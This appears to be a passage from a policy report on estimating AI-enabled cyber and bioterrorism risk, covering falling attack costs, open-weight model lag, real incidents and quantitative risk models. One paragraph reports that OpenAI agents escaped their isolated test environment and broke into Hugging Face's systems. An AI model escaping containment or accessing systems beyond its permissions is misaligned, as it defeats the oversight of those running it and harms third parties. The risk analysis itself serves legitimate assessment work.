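The first comparison comes from Carlini and colleagues, and the second and third from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Converted to annual rates, the first three imply that costs fell by factors of about 32, 15 and 9,000 a year. The 9,000-fold figure is plainly not a trend, because it compares two companies' advertised prices. Those prices depend on business strategy as well as computing costs, and DeepSeek happened to charge very little.

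The date on which a cut expires depends little on whether costs fall 15-fold or 32-fold a year. If the reducible part of a path's cost has to fall 100-fold before an adversary can afford the path, that takes about 1.7 years at the slower rate and 1.3 at the faster one. An annual review of the assessment would come before the cut expires in either case.

A steady rate of cost decline can still be badly misleading, because it only covers tasks the older model could already do. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy at any level of spending the test allowed, while GPT-6 Astra solved it at a median cost of $429. The change came with a single release, much as the leak of the tool behind WannaCry changed that tool's price overnight. Tokens had not become cheaper than those of earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $2.30 per million tokens, compared with $0.85 for Opus 4.6 on The Last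 Ones. Someone tracking only token prices would have seen an increase and missed the much larger change in what they could buy.

According to Engadget, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This applies especially to the attack paths such an analysis discarded, since nobody has been watching them.

### When open-weight models catch up

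A developer can't monitor or restrict the use of an open-weight model, so pruning a threat because of safeguards is justified only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February, but on cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, but the ranges are closer to a complete attack.

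The estimate also depends on which closed models the open ones are catching up with. GLM-5.2 matched models released before the large improvements of April 2026, and AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those improvements as quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it significantly less capable than the newest closed models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* notes that it was nevertheless better than GLM-5.2. These findings are consistent with a lag of several months but can't establish its exact length.

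If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one with abilities similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. AISI expects that comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models during 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. An assessment meant to last for a year or more shouldn't assume that safeguards will keep this level of help away from ordinary criminals.

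Open-weight models may be cheaper as well. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model got less far through the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time, so its lower price doesn't make it the better value for an attacker. An agent that can't get past a necessary step can't complete the attack at any price, however many times the attacker runs it.

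### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign of its kind conducted almost entirely by AI. Like WannaCry, it is poor evidence about weak attackers, but it suggests that agents can save a capable attacker a great deal of labour.

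The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows more about what agents can do on a live network. During a test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human adversary had chosen the target, so the case says nothing about a criminal's budget or intentions. It does make it harder to dismiss results from simulated networks as artificial. (Booz Allen, which also describes this incident, is a defence contractor and uses it to argue for faster American investment in AI for cyber offence and defence.)

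The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. These more ordinary attacks exploited weaknesses that were already known. The AI tools made them faster, more persistent and cheaper, but gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers had lacked. This is close to what Carlini and colleagues expected. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity without fundamentally changing what attackers want.

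Incident counts can't yet show how large the effect is. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. These totals don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and victims often can't tell. When an attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in November, the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but investigators hadn't finished their work. AI companies can see misuse by their own customers but not what people do with downloaded models, so the known cases probably under-represent open-weight models.

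The observed attacks are consistent with the range results. Most of the NCSC's cases came before or soon after the release of the models that solved Zero Energy, and the versions AISI tested had no safeguards. Attackers also have little reason to spend resources on new methods while old weaknesses remain open. The autumn's attacks therefore show what attackers had needed so far, and don't establish that AI can only speed up familiar attacks.

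OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyber in February 2026, as a precaution, and had announced on September 1 that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first at the higher Critical level. That level can mean devising new attacks on well-defended targets when given a general goal. Zero Energy supports part of that judgement, since the models received only an objective and worked out their own methods. It doesn't show that they could attack well-defended targets, because nobody was defending the range.

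OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. An analyst who discards a path because the adversary lacks unrestricted access to Astra is relying on OpenAI's safeguards and on nobody stealing the model, rather than on limits to the adversary's own skill or money.

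## Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

A measured cost such as $168 for a run of GPT-6.2 Astra helps to show whether an adversary could pay for an attack. How many people would try it, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do are separate questions. Quantitative risk models try to answer all of them, usually with some version of this formula:

expected harm per year = number of able actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

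Quantitative risk models estimate what share of each class of attackers could carry out an attack, whereas a hard cut-off treats the whole class as able or unable. An unlikely path therefore gets a small number in these models and still counts toward the total risk.

### A model of lone-actor bioterrorism

Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, an AI governance non-profit, models one threat in detail: an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose such small actors partly because they are among the least able today, so AI could help them the most. The model excludes states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax, so his totals are closer to a lower bound on biological risk from AI than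 to an estimate of all of it.

The model has six parameters. The first four differ between groups of people, and the last two are the same for everyone. Square brackets here and below give 90% intervals.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and technology graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 [40,000–400,000] | 20 million [10–40 million] | 200 million [100–400 million] |
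| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% [5–50%] | 1% [0.1–4%] | 0.05% [0.005–0.2%] |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 65% [40–100%] | 26% [10–70%] | 26% [10–70%] |
| Attempts per million able people per year | 0.3 [0.03–3] | 0.03 [0.003–0.3] | 0.01 [0.003–0.3] |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% [10–40%] | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million [0.1–10 million] | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

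The first row contains a budget test. Righetti starts from the number of Americans with each kind of education, removes those who couldn't spare the $10,000 to $100,000 that experts think the equipment costs, and scales the result up to the world. He assumes that about 60% of the PhDs and science graduates could afford it, but only about 30% of other people. His model keeps that 30%, whereas an analyst who tested only a typical person without a science degree would discard the whole group.

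The second row depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. From past terrorist plots and a survey, Righetti estimates that the number still trying roughly halves each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in at least one month, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. (He also checked the pattern against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships, which he admits are very different activities.)

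For the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. Their median estimates of a science graduate's chance of succeeding in the laboratory were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Righetti combines these answers with the estimates of persistence and calculates that 85% of successes would come from people who put in at least six months. A profile with a time limit of just under six months might fairly describe the typical novice, since most would have given up by then, but it would leave out most of the novices who succeed.

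Experts disagree widely about who could succeed in the laboratory. Some told Righetti that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their specialism, while others said that most novices could succeed with online courses. He knew of no public study that had tested novices. In a later trial by Hong and colleagues, about 7% of novices without AI completed the core tasks. This suggests that a success rate of 1% may be too low an estimate, although the trial's conditions were easier than those of a real project.

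The practical obstacles in the third row include obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti's summary tables label this row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed. The figure for science graduates is 26% in one table, 33% in another and 50% in the text. These inconsistencies matter less because other parameters are uncertain by factors of ten or more. His evidence suggested a success rate of about 20% for novices in general, but he raised it because someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable or determined. This correction is useful because an analyst who multiplies success rates for typical people at every step will underestimate the chance that somebody gets through them all.

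The number of attempts is much harder to estimate. Past terrorists' interest in such weapons suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which Righetti uses as a comparison for rare violence, suggest about 0.1. Survey respondents estimated 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs, though Righetti suspects that some misread the question. Public records may miss many attempts. They show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, while some experts believed that more than 10 people a year had such intentions.

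Righetti bases his estimate of the chance of an epidemic heavily on private conversations, and he withholds some of his reasoning because it could help an attacker. Survey respondents mostly fell into two opposing camps on this question, so he gives their answers little weight. He bases his estimate of the death toll on natural epidemics. Most of the estimates he compares put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore comes from outcomes that are very unlikely even if an epidemic occurs.

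### What the simulation adds

Righetti combines the parameters by simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from its range of uncertainty, multiplies the values, and repeats the process 100,000 times. He reports a central value and a 90% interval from the resulting spread of possible totals.

Multiplying the central values does not reproduce the simulated total. The baseline chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, and 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, but the simulation gives about 2,000. Such a gap is normal when the distributions are skewed, because the median of a product generally differs from the product of the typical inputs. Readers should use the simulated totals rather than rebuild them from the table.

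Righetti calls the 2,000 figure "expected deaths", but it appears to be a median. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, his interval of 146 to 35,000 implies a mean about four times as high, or some 8,000 deaths a year. Residual risk is an expected value, so an analyst using this model to estimate the risk that a cut leaves out would need the mean.

### Adding AI to the model

The main AI scenario assumes that future systems pass two tests. In a controlled trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding virology procedure within three months. In a separate exercise, graduates use AI to write attack plans that judges rate as satisfactory. Hong and colleagues found no such rise on their core tasks with mid-2025 models, so the first test requires a stronger effect than any public trial has shown.

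| | Baseline | With AI, before further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Able people | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.0% [0.15–13%] |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |

The risk grows only sevenfold, less than the growth in the number of able people, even though Righetti assumes that people without a biology PhD become twice as likely to try once success is easier. That assumption matters because the effects of ability and willingness multiply. In his model, if science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. An uplift trial can measure the change in laboratory success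 but reveals almost nothing about the change in attempts.

Risk can also rise when the number of capable people stays the same. In another scenario, AI helps attackers identify a virus that is more likely to spread and kill. The number of capable people in the model remains 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to about 52,000 a year [4,000–985,000]. An assessor who checked only whether more adversaries now had the resources for this path would miss the increase.

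Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% [0.01–1%] a year without the AI advance and 0.6% [0.1–3.3%] with it. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 without the advance to 8,000 with it. The subject experts, taken separately from the superforecasters, thought AI would raise the number of able people to about 350,000, roughly a third of Righetti's figure.

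This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning, which probably drew their answers towards his, and some reviewers' intervals didn't overlap. The larger survey avoided this influence by not showing respondents his estimates, but they had less information than the reviewers and sometimes seem to have misunderstood the questions. There are no past epidemics of this kind to check any of these estimates against.

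The reviewers' median low and high estimates differed by about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths. The estimate of the number of people, which is the part of the model closest to resource-based pruning, is therefore also the best supported.

### Replacing a time limit with a curve

Clymer and colleagues (2025) treat persistence similarly in a model of uplift. They define a novice as someone with less than $30,000. A time-cost curve gives a novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent, and a willingness-to-pay distribution gives the share of novices who would spend that much time. Combining the two gives the group's overall success rate.

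Suppose that 1,000 novices attempt a path. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Time before giving up | Novices | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 600 | 0% | 0.5% | 0 | 3 |
| 3 months | 250 | 1% | 5% | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 months | 100 | 3% | 12% | 3 | 12 |
| 12 months | 50 | 10% | 25% | 5 | 12.5 |
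| Total | 1,000 | | | 10.5 | 40 |

Suppose an analyst keeps a path only if a novice would have at least a 50% chance of completing it within a year. Nobody reaches 50% in either column, so the analyst discards the path both before and after AI, even though the expected number of successes almost quadruples. With a 20% cut-off, the analyst would keep the path once AI is available but would still count the 10.5 expected successes without AI as zero.

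In the table, AI adds the most successes among people who stop after three months, because there are more of them and their chance of success rises fivefold. The 50 most persistent people's share of successes falls from nearly half without AI to less than a third with it. Righetti similarly concludes that AI could greatly raise novices' overall success only if it sped up people who currently give up after three to six months.

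With the two curves, unlike a single time limit, an assessor can also compare how much each uncertainty matters. If 100 people were willing to work for a year rather than 50, with the extra 50 coming from the one-month group, expected successes with AI would rise from 40 to about 52. If instead the one-month success rate were 2% rather than 0.5%, expected successes would rise to 49.

The distribution softens the time limit, but the $30,000 ceiling is still a hard cut-off, so an assessor has to consider richer adversaries separately.

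### Modelling cyberattacks step by step

Two papers published in December 2025 by a team led by the non-profit SaferAI apply the same general approach to cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build nine models. Each model covers one kind of attacker, target and attack, and the attackers range from amateurs who send deceptive emails to states that spy on one another.

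The models estimate the four quantities in the formula at the start of this section, with harm in dollars. This invented example shows how modest changes can combine:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 16% | 24% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $80 million | $190 million |

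Expected damage more than doubles, although no single quantity grows by more than half. An analyst who asked only whether AI made the attack possible would record no change, because the groups could already carry it out.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps from a standard list of 14 attacker objectives, such as gaining initial access. Every step must succeed, and experts estimate the chance of each one assuming the previous step worked. In their example, three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 80% give an overall chance of 16%, and raising the second to 60% gives 24%.

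The team considered full attack trees but rejected them. A tree describes one specific network, which may not represent the many networks that criminals attack, and it needs more estimates than experts can realistically supply. With the simpler structure, however, experts must mentally account for the different routes through a network that a tree would show separately.

The starting figures describe attacks with little or no AI and come mostly from incident reports, police and security companies. An expert checks each model. In one test of these checks, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three falsified numbers.

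The next stage connects AI ability to the estimates. The team ranked the tasks in two public tests of hacking skill by difficulty. They then asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a particular step if a given task were the hardest its AI could do. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers as a group and could revise them. A simulation combined the final estimates, using one expert's answers at a time to keep the assumptions consistent.

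Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. One model required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. Their estimates covered a single scenario, in which organised criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the team used estimates from a language model instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

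Relying on simulated experts is a serious weakness. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less, which may be because the simulated experts were less diverse, not because they knew more.

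AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateurs sending deceptive emails. The estimated risk fell in the other two, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. No single factor consistently drove the results, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

Murray and colleagues attribute these falls partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools could mislead or slow down attackers, and partly to how the experts expressed uncertainty. The models calculate the mean of some quantities as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the damage without AI is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, which gives a mean of $23.5 million. A simulated expert then estimates that the damage with AI is most likely $11 million, with a range of $8 million to $14 million, which gives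 a mean of $11 million. The most likely damage has risen, but the estimated risk has more than halved because the expert left out the high values. An analyst who discarded the espionage path because of such a result would be relying on an artefact of how the expert expressed uncertainty.

The results also describe AI as it was in October 2025, well before the AI models that solved AISI's simulated networks. A second set of results, which assumes an AI that can do every task in the two tests, shows considerably higher risk. This set may now be the better guide, but neither test covers skills such as deceiving people, and the risk models don't account for better defences.

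Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They regard the results as illustrative and better suited to comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. This limits the results' value for pruning, because discarding a scenario requires confidence that its number is below some absolute limit, which a rough ranking can't provide.

### From a risk model to a threshold

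Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it. The network starts with the AI's test score, continues through the four factors, and ends with annual damage, so entering a score produces a probability distribution for annual damage.

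A regulator could use such a network in reverse to set a threshold, by choosing how much risk to tolerate and then finding the lowest test score at which the model's risk exceeds that limit. Murray and colleagues give the example of a score above which one could be 90% confident that expected annual damage is more than $1 billion. They compare this with aviation, where American regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours.

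Suppose that a regulator will accept a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion, and that a network gives these invented results:

| Hardest test task the AI can do | Chance of more than $1 billion in damage | Same chance if attackers are twice as numerous as assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 4% |
| Medium | 6% | 12% |
| Hard | 25% | 42% |

The threshold is at the hard task under the original estimates and at the medium task if there are twice as many attackers. The regulator can see which assumption moved the threshold, but couldn't if a company simply declared a capability dangerous.

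The threshold's accuracy depends on expert judgement about how test scores relate to attacks. A network with one test score for each factor can also give wrong estimates if the test measures the wrong skill. An estimate of mean damage can fail to reflect rare disasters, because experts find it hard to allow for extreme outcomes when they estimate an average. For catastrophic misuse, a limit on the chance of exceeding some number of deaths would probably be safer than a limit on expected damage alone.

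### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics can reasonably object that a figure such as 1.0% a year looks like a measurement but is largely a series of guesses. Righetti had to estimate how many people would attempt something that nobody is known to have done, and reasonable comparisons gave estimates that differed tenfold. His interval for deaths in the AI scenario spans a factor of about 250, and people may quote the 14,000 figure without it.

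A hard cut-off also assigns a probability to each attack path it discards: exactly zero, with no uncertainty interval. Suppose that an attack would kill a million people and that experts put its probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Expected deaths are then between 10 and 1,000 a year, which is too wide a range to settle how much to spend on prevention. Discarding the path sets expected deaths to zero, which is more precise than the experts' estimate but less accurate, since none of them believes the figure is zero.

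Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers also let experts identify exactly where they disagree, which words such as "significant" don't. Two assessors who disagree about a discarded path may find, for example, that they agree about the resources it requires and differ only about how many people would persist for a year. They could then look for evidence on that point.

Leaving a path out is no more cautious than giving it a rough number, even though that number may be inaccurate. An analyst with no basis for a central estimate can still state an upper bound, which is all that the soundness test and the limit on residual risk require.

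Quantitative models can also implicitly assign zero risk to some threats. Murray and colleagues began with 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, and used past incidents and plausibility to "prune" them before any calculation. For instance, they removed amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets as unrealistic. The cyber models are also hard to apply to attacks that have never happened. If no unskilled hacker has ever attacked a uranium plant, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. The team would have to estimate a new absolute number, which it recognises as a different and harder problem. Treating the sum of the nine scenarios as the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks would therefore repeat the mistake of a hard cut-off, because it would count every other attack as harmless.
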